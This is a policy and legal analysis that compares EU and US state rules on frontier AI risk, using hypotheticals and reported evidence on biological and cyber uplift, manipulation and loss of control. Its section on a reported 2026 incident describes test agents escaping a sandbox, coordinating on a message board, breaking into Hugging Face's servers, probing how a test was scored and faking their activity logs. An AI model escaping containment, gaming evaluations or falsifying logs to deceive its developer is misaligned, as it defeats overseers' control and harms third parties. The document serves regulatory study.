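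The developer would probably not have to report the injuries to California. Critical safety incidents include harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the natural reading is that such a risk has materialised only when an incident passes the threshold. A regulator could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised on a small scale, but that reading would leave the threshold with little purpose in the reporting rules. If the novice had been running a stolen copy of the model, however, the developer would have to report even one injury.

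### Second case: criminals direct an attack on hospitals

Suppose a gang directs a model throughout an attack on a hospital chain, causing $2 billion in losses. The gang did not steal the model, and the model followed the gang's instructions. The answers are again an interpretation, not a ruling.

The Code covers this risk because "enabling" includes helping people, and hospitals are clearly "critical systems". The provider's best defence is that the gang was skilled enough to do the same damage without the model, so the model met neither of the Code's two tests, lowering barriers or increasing the impact. That defence might still fail, because the Code introduces the tests with "This includes", and its glossary treats a list after "includes" as a minimum. A model might therefore enable an attack in some other way.

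The deadline for reporting the attack depends on how badly it disrupted the hospitals. A provider has two days if its model led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If the hospitals could restore their systems, the provider would have five days, the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's definition does not cover the attack, because the gang's commands were human intervention and its monitoring was human supervision. The $2 billion does not change this, and neither would the deaths of 60 patients. The clause on models that evade control is unlikely to apply, since the model obeyed its users. Even if the gang had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, it would be more natural to say that the gang, not the model, had evaded the developer's control.

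The developer might still have had to assess the risk beforehand. If its tests suggested that the model could carry out such an attack alone, an unsupervised attack was foreseeable and could be catastrophic. The developer would also have to work out how much of the damage was to property, because the total could fall below $1 billion if income lost from cancelled operations was excluded.

The developer would probably not have to report the harm itself under SB 53. No weights were stolen, the model did not escape control or deceive the developer, and the attack was not the kind of conduct that makes a risk catastrophic under the law. California's Office of Emergency Services might therefore never receive a report, while the AI Office could receive one within days of the provider learning about its model's role.

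### Evidence on biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The developers' safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests, were off, so they cannot explain the results.

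Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). But the trial could also have missed a real effect, because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

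Some of the other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So if 100 novices with only the internet achieved ten successes, 100 with a model might achieve about 14, but the number could be anywhere from seven to 26.

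Tests on computers showed much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices using models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices using models 28%, and recent models alone between 55% and 61%. OpenAI's o3, which participants in the laboratory trial could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities by early 2025, according to a post by one of the trial's organisers published by METR (2026).

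A model can give expert-level answers without clearly making novices more capable in a laboratory. If "expert-level" in SB 53 refers to the quality of a model's answers, most leading models would probably qualify, and the phrase would do little to distinguish dangerous models from the rest. Most cases would then depend on the requirement of a material contribution to mass casualties, which is largely a question of uplift.

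A developer could object that high test scores do not mean a model gives expert-level help in practice. In the trial, models frequently gave novices wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a notice in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This suggests that a lack of practical skill was not the novices' only problem. An expert would presumably have made fewer of these errors or noticed them. But the errors came from mid-2025 models, so a developer could not rely on them as evidence about a newer model.

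The trial gives providers only limited help in applying the Code's uplift test. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test "acquisition", which the Code lists separately. They also tested only novices, whereas the Code covers models that increase the impact of skilled attackers as well. The Code does not define how large an effect must be to count as "significant". A provider might dismiss an increase of 1.4 times, but the AI Office could disagree if the same factor applied to thousands of would-be attackers. The Code also directs signatories to consider how models are likely to develop when they identify risks, but the data on this are poor.

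Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave more worrying results than the trial. Non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". The first finding is compatible with the trial's result because it concerns writing a protocol, not carrying it out. The second is harder to reconcile with the trial, though differences in the tasks, the models or the participants' training could explain the conflict.

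### Evidence on cyberattacks

AISI's cyber tests measure what a model can do alone, which matters under California's definition. Its hardest tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network was small and had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

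A newer version of Mythos completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) also used a set of narrower tasks to estimate how quickly models were improving. It measured how long a task could be, in human expert time, for models to still complete it with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate would take models from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 2.8 hours, and the later rate to tasks of nearly six hours. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although the estimates for the longest tasks rest on only six examples.

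On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range, which had stronger security controls and no planted attack route. The range took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours.

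The result is limited because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. But better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the models could have improved their performance, and AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

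The December test is strong evidence on SB 53's human-oversight condition. AISI gave the models only an objective, which is close to an attack with "no meaningful human oversight", so a developer with a similar model would find it difficult to dismiss unsupervised attacks as unforeseeable. The test is much weaker evidence on the amount of harm, since breaking into a small simulated network does not show that a model could cause $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not require a cyberattack to be "expert-level", so the difficulty of the tasks matters only as an indication of the damage a model could cause.

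The results are only indirect evidence under the Code, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker and had no control group like the one in the biology trial. They still suggest that barriers have fallen. If a model needs only an objective, a novice who can set it running may not need much skill, and $168 is a trivial sum for a criminal gang. But AISI's specialists prepared the test, and a novice might struggle to obtain a model without safeguards or to gain initial access to a real network. A trial that compared novices and professionals with and without models would provide much better evidence on the Code's two tests. The American government's cyber benchmark might include a similar comparison, but it is classified.

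The Jakarta Post also reported recent "AI-assisted" attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. If a model's assistance made such an attack possible, the Code's definition of cyber offence would probably cover the risk. California's definition would not cover the attacks if people were running them, as the word "assisted" suggests.

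## Loss of control, manipulation and societal risks compared

The EU's Code and California's SB 53 both cover models that escape human control. Only the Code also requires developers to assess manipulation and look for risks to fundamental rights, the environment and society. The first serious test of the rules on loss of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody was injured, which mattered much more under California's law than under the EU's.

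### Losing control and evading control

The Code, as published on the Future of Life Institute's page, defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists several possible causes. A model may be misaligned and pursue something other than what people intend or value. It may reason about itself, for example by working out that someone is testing it. It may also copy or improve itself, deceive people, resist changes to its goals, seek power, or autonomously create and improve other AI models.

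California's SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user among the conduct that can make a risk catastrophic. President Biden's 2023 order also referred to evasion, but only by deception or obfuscation, while SB 53 covers any method.

The Code defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, while SB 53 defines it by what the model does. The difference would matter if a power company let a model balance its grid for ten years and the engineers who could do the job by hand retired. Even if the model followed every instruction, nobody could switch it off without causing a blackout. People would arguably have lost the ability to shut it down, as the Code puts it, but the model would not have evaded anyone's control, which is what SB 53 describes.

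Most cases would fit both SB 53's description and the Code's. An agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop has evaded the user's control, and the user cannot reliably direct it. The two frameworks differ more in how much harm they require. SB 53 counts evasion only if it could foreseeably contribute to harm above the law's threshold for casualties or damage. The Code's signatories must assess loss of control for every model with systemic risk, even if they cannot describe how harm on that scale would happen.

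### From a test result to a death

A hypothetical agent runs the machines in a warehouse. In testing, it ignores a stop command in 3 runs out of 200. After its release, it ignores a real stop command for an hour while the building is empty. A month later it ignores another, and a forklift kills a worker.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency found in testing | Part of the risk assessment and the report to the AI Office | Part of the risk assessment if it could contribute to a catastrophe, but not a reportable incident |
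| Event without injury | Probably a near miss, which can require a new assessment | Not reportable unless the model deceived its developer |
| Event with one death | Serious incident | Critical safety incident, if the developer lost control of the model |

The Code defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories do not have to report each near miss separately, but a near miss may require them to update their report on the model. Some events count as serious incidents even if no one is injured, including serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property or the environment.

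California's law does give the state some information about tendencies. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including risks from models getting around oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer that saw no way for the warehouse agent's fault to cause mass casualties could leave it out.

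After the worker's death, the developer might still argue that it had not lost control of the agent, which simply had a software fault. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so it does not settle the question.

### Models that deceive their developers

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of them require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

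The deception has to target the developer. A model that falsifies its activity log so that the developer's monitoring software does not detect it copying files may meet this part of the test, but a model that lies to a customer about a refund does not.

The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Testers often give a model a motive and an opportunity to lie to see whether it will. If the law required a report every time a model lied in such a test, developers might run fewer tests. Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which ties this trigger to the law's threshold of harm, although an incident can be reportable without anyone being hurt.

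SB 53 does not define deception, whereas the Code defines it as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. This includes a model recognising that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly. The definition does not require deciding whether a model has intentions, but it might not cover an isolated lie.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents (programs in which a model carries out a long task without supervision) to an isolated environment. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable, unreleased model. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test or attack a real company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their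 Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reported. Early accounts describe an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR's August investigation concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and that other customers' models and datasets were unaffected.

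The incident fits the Code's description of loss of control because OpenAI had not been able to direct the agents reliably, though it could presumably have shut them down once it knew what they were doing. The agents' messages to each other also resemble "colluding", one of the tendencies the Code lists. The Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, whether or not anyone is hurt. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* called the incident a real-world example of the systemic risks the AI Act was designed to address.

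The agents' behaviour matched two items on the list of conduct in California's SB 53, because they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the damage was far less than $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. The incident also fell outside the law's category for loss of control, but only because nobody had died or been injured.

The remaining trigger covers deception. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR's investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they deceived the developer.

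KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. Their reading better fits the exclusion's words "this behavior". They consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the incident caused limited financial harm and was far from causing mass casualties. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents jointly attacking a real company are strong evidence of what a more damaging attack might look like, but the statute does not specify how much evidence is enough.

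### Reports to California and the EU

No report of the incident under SB 53 is publicly known. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for one. He spoke before METR published its findings about the logs, but a spokesperson for the office also told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. California's attorney general has announced an investigation. The New York and Illinois laws define critical safety incidents identically, but neither was in force.

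European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them "bilaterally" before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had found three cases in which its models gained access to outside organisations during tests. The officials did not describe these contacts as formal reports of serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

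The Commission has been more specific about two other OpenAI cases. It confirmed receiving an incident report about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. According to an investigation described in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July, making 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems.

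The German case exposes a gap in the EU's rules too. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence does not clearly fall under any of the Code's reporting deadlines. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but nobody has explained which duty it was fulfilling.

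It is also disputed whether the Act applies to tests inside a laboratory. Lawyers cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) believe that its research exemption covers testing, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. A Commission official believes that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Code supports the official's view, since it calls for signatories to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but it cannot extend the Act's scope. OpenAI's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market.

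The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging their voluntary documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). As of October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Senator Wiener believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Arnold and Llerena propose a different test, under which developers would report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or expose failures of safety and security. Loss of control or deception would still trigger a report but would no longer be a precondition for one. They argue that regulators often need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or had become more dangerous, so the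 law should not require developers to establish this first. Their approach would produce more reports of minor events, but the added burden would be small because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

### Harmful manipulation

Under the Code, harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Because the targets can be "high-stakes decision-makers", influencing one person may be enough. For example, a model could qualify by winning a central bank governor's trust over several weeks to influence an interest-rate decision.

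The Code emphasises long conversations and influence that people do not notice or cannot reasonably detect. It covers models that "significantly" enhance the ability to persuade, deceive or target people, which it says could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. The word "distortion" suggests more than changing someone's mind. Few people would say that a chatbot distorts smokers' behaviour if it persuades them to quit by giving them accurate facts.

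Recent evidence suggests that models are already very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a June preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with people who persuade others for a living or in competition. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

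The donation result is especially relevant to the Code because it measures what people did, not only what they said they believed. Skilled canvassers are also a demanding baseline, since a political campaign could hire them instead of using a model. But a campaign can hire only so many canvassers, and a model can talk to millions of people at once, so the practical uplift could be much larger than a factor of three. The result does not establish distortion, because honest arguments may also lead people to donate. A provider would need to test separately how well its model persuades people of falsehoods, or persuades people who do not know they are talking to a machine.

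SB 53 would cover very little manipulation. If a model acting on its own tricked people into handing over more than $1 billion, the law might cover that as theft, if a court treated the whole fraud as one incident. It would not cover an influence campaign that changed an election result, because changing votes is neither one of the listed crimes nor damage to property.

### Fundamental rights, the environment and society

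The Code requires providers to look for risks beyond the four mandatory ones, and largely lets them decide which of these are systemic. Among environmental risks, for example, the emissions from training a large model are probably not specific to high-impact capabilities, because training a badly designed one would also use a lot of electricity. A better candidate would be the risk that a model could help a careless company engineer an organism that spreads through wild habitats, because that danger comes from what the model can do.

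Risks to society as a whole are even harder to delimit. One of the Code's examples is concentration of power. If a government could replace thousands of officials with a model that never refused an order, it would no longer depend on people who might object to illegal orders. A provider could test whether its model follows illegal orders, but it would struggle to estimate in advance how much power a government would gain by using it.

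The Code's incident-reporting rules cover some of these harms even if the provider did not classify them as systemic risks beforehand. A signatory must report when its model leads, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", or to serious harm to the environment. If recruiters used a model to screen applications and it unlawfully rejected disabled candidates, the provider could have to report the discrimination once it learned of it, even if it had concluded that this risk was not specific to advanced models. California's SB 53 would cover neither the risk nor the event.

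The Commission appears to give rights more weight than the Code's mandatory list does. When its enforcement powers were about to begin, it named "threats to fundamental rights" as a systemic risk alongside the four in the Code, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Code's objectives, as Samwald and colleagues set them out, include protecting democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Neither statement adds a fifth mandatory risk, but a provider that dismissed every risk to rights with little analysis should expect questions.

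### The dispute over breadth

In the United States, free speech is the most serious objection to adding manipulation to a catastrophic-risk law. The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report on "harmful manipulation" could face the same challenge, because a developer would have to state which kinds of political persuasion it considered harmful.

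A legislature could reduce the problem by regulating methods instead of opinions. It might require developers to measure and publish how far a model can change people's minds on any subject when those people do not know they are talking to a machine. Courts would probably accept this more readily than a duty to judge political content. A duty to make models less persuasive would be harder to defend because it would also weaken arguments for lawful causes. The EU faces the same tension, and the Code names freedom of expression among the interests providers should consider.

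Another objection is that legislators can count deaths and dollars but not distorted beliefs. Studies like the one by AISI and Oxford partly answer this, because they measure persuasion at least as directly as the biology trials measure uplift. Measuring the effect on a real election is much harder. If a campaign persuaded 5,000 of 5 million voters to switch sides, the margin would change by 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. A normal opinion poll, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points, could not reliably detect a shift of one voter in a thousand. This is a good reason not to base the legal threshold on a measured effect on an election, but a law could base it on the model's tested capabilities instead, as the Code does.

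Supporters of a narrow law also worry that a company that has to analyse dozens of social problems may give less attention to the few risks that could kill thousands of people. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter shared some of this concern. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces beside the Code, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". That limit would keep manipulation on the list, since persuasion can improve with each new model, but exclude much ordinary discrimination. American legislators could likewise add manipulation to their laws without adopting the EU's whole search for risks.

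The best argument for a broader law is that some serious harm builds up gradually. If ten million people discussed politics with a chatbot every week, and it lastingly changed the views of one in a thousand, it would change the views of 10,000 people a week, or about 520,000 a year if they were different people each week. SB 53 would not cover this total because it requires a single incident, and no single conversation would qualify. Such changes may also be as hard to undo as a physical disaster, because correcting the model does not restore people's earlier beliefs, institutions or skills.

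Opponents can reply that slow harm, unlike a released pathogen, gives legislators time to respond. That is true only if somebody is measuring the harm, and incident reports are poorly suited to detecting a change that has no identifiable incidents. Attributing the harm is harder still. If five companies' chatbots all made voters a little more hostile to each other, alongside television and social media, no regulator could easily say how much each model had contributed. A duty to monitor these effects and publish the data would be easier to justify than a duty to withhold a model because of them.

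## What firms operating in both markets must do

As of December 2026, a developer that sells one frontier model in Europe and the United States has binding duties under EU and Californian law. New York and Illinois laws will add more on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer the same models nationwide, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, since the states share a definition of catastrophic risk but differ on deadlines, registration and audits.

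The EU column in this table assumes that the developer has signed the Code.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | Federal regime (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Order signed 2 June 2026; framework completed around 1 August |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, normally above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California | Developers that volunteer a model |
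| Framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published, in more detail | Published | None |
| Model report | Sent to the AI Office before release | Published by the day of release | As California | As California, with machine-readable summaries | None, but up to 30 days' government access |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Independent evaluators test most new models | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Government testing |
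| Who sees the documents | The AI Office; the public may get summaries | The public, except incident reports and assessments of internal use | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report | Federal agencies |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | None |

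New York requires developers' frameworks to cover the same ten topics as California does, but its wording is stronger. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer might satisfy California by writing that it consults outside experts on biological risk, but New York would probably expect it to explain what the experts test and when. New York's new AI office could also make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks and more information about incidents.

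New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its main owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the law's running costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. But each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a missing name would be easy to notice.

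Outside evaluators under the EU's Code test the model, while Illinois auditors check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework. A developer could therefore pass the Illinois audit by following a weak framework. METR notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days, and that they may need a version of the model with minimal safeguards. A biosecurity laboratory might be well suited to the EU work, and an accounting firm to much of the Illinois work. Companies that signed the White House Accord have also promised to hire an external auditor.

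### One framework for every listed risk

A developer can avoid much duplication by writing one framework that covers every risk on any of the lists. The framework can start with the Code's four mandatory risks, because that list is the longest, and add whatever the states require. A single test of whether a model helps novices make a nerve agent can support both the confidential EU report and the public Californian one. SB 53 makes this easier by letting a developer include the required information in a larger document, such as the technical report it publishes with a new model. The law firm Freshfields predicted in 2025 that companies already meeting the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be well placed to comply with SB 53.

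METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for such a document. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer, so it does not show any real company's policy, and METR warns that following it would not necessarily reduce risk to an acceptable level. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November, METR added SB 53's requirements, including reports on risks from a developer's internal use of its models. It also added a key showing which passages came from which law.

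The template first identifies risks, always selecting the Code's four risks for further assessment, and then sets a tier for each. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most thieves from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities.

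The August version also shows how a tier that is reasonable as a judgement about danger can still leave legal gaps. METR set the weapons tier at expert-level guidance on chemical or biological attacks that could kill more than 100 people. It left out radiological weapons, which it expected to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because a model cannot supply the material. But the Code and SB 53 both name all four kinds of weapon. A developer that copied the tier would also still have to assess a chlorine attack that might kill 70 people, since California's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries. For harmful manipulation, the template tells developers to define a measurable tier themselves, whereas METR drafted tiers for the other three risks.

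OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. The April 2025 version dropped it and kept three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It signed the Code a few months later and so had to assess manipulation for the EU, even though its main public framework no longer tracked persuasion.

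In September 2025, two months after the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This wording is close to the Code's, so Google could use much the same analysis in both markets, although California does not require it to assess this risk.

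In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering CBRN threats, cyber offence, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic presented the framework in its announcement as its answer to SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, but did not list manipulation there among the risks covered.

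Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these companies also has a separate framework for the EU, because signatories seldom have to publish what they send to the AI Office. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have given the AI Office a full analysis of manipulation without publishing it.

### Where one framework is not enough

The simplest problem is that companies and regulators use different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that could kill 500 people falls below that level but far above California's threshold. A company can assess each risk from the lowest level of harm that any regulator covers, then record which legal thresholds the risk exceeds. The Code has no minimum number of casualties, so the EU assessment will usually be the broadest.

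Publication requirements are harder to reconcile. Freshfields describes the EU system as prescriptive and based on submissions to regulators, while California has developers publish higher-level documents. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from its published Californian documents, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The EU report will therefore often contain much more, such as the exact tests a model failed.

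The two versions still have to be consistent, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer told the AI Office that its model might help terrorists make a pathogen, but told the Californian public that the risk was negligible, the EU report would be strong evidence against the developer. California's attorney general might have trouble obtaining that report, but an employee could reveal the contradiction. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

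A combined framework also creates a legal risk in California, because SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework enforceable. Suppose a company promises in its public framework to test every new model for political manipulation, then skips a test. The company could argue that SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, which would exclude this promise. That argument is reasonable but untested, so a cautious company might put its EU-only commitments in a separate document or a clearly labelled chapter. From 2028, the same uncertainty could affect Illinois audits.

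If the NSA told a developer under the federal framework that its model had exceeded the classified cyber threshold, that finding would be important evidence for the EU risk assessment, but US secrecy law could prevent the developer from sharing it with the Commission. The framework is confidential, so outsiders do not know whether developers receive detailed results or only a verdict. A developer can reduce the problem by running its own unclassified tests and reporting the results. But if those results were reassuring and the NSA's were not, the developer would have to describe the risk honestly without revealing the NSA's finding.

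Export controls could also block access that the EU requires. During the June 2026 ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models, a European evaluator or AI Office official would have needed an American licence to test either model lawfully. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so the conflict did not arise. In a longer dispute, a developer might have to choose between breaking American export law and failing to give the Commission access to a model already on the EU market. The developer could hire American evaluators and send only their written findings, but the US government might restrict those too, and the Commission could still insist on its own tests.

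### A theft, an outage and a death

A shared procedure needs the most care with reporting deadlines. In this hypothetical case, set in March 2027, a gang steals the weights of a frontier model and uses the model to attack a Spanish power grid. The attack destroys equipment that engineers cannot restore, and a man who depends on a ventilator at home dies during the outage. The developer has signed the Code and has more than $500 million in revenue. The left column shows the dates when the developer learns of each event and its model's role.

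| What the developer learns | EU deadline | California deadline | New York and Illinois deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: a gang has stolen the weights | 6 March (5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach) | None yet | None yet |
| 9 March: the gang used the model to disable the grid | 11 March (2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure) | None yet | None yet |
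| 14 March: a man died because of the outage | 24 March (10 days for a death) | 29 March (15 days for weight theft that results in death) | 17 March (72 hours, on the same ground) |
| 14 March: other patients are still in danger | No separate deadline | 15 March (24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury) | 15 March (24 hours, on the same ground) |

The theft alone does not start any state deadline because, under the three laws, stolen weights are a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The outage probably does not start one either. The gang was directing the model, so even damage above $1 billion would not meet the states' definition of a catastrophic cyberattack. If the model had attacked the grid without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in property damage, the state deadlines would have started on 9 March.

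The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of death or serious physical injury, so an imminent risk alone does not trigger it. If the gang announced on 1 March that it would attack a hospital the next day, the theft would not yet have injured anyone, so the rule would arguably not require a warning. The 24-hour report goes to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police, and does not replace the later report to the state's AI regulator.

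The deadlines also start at different points. The EU's starts when there is a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. California's starts on "discovering" the incident, so a developer might argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation linked the stolen model to the death. The New York and Illinois laws leave less room for delay, because their 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, they can also start when the developer formally determines that one has occurred.

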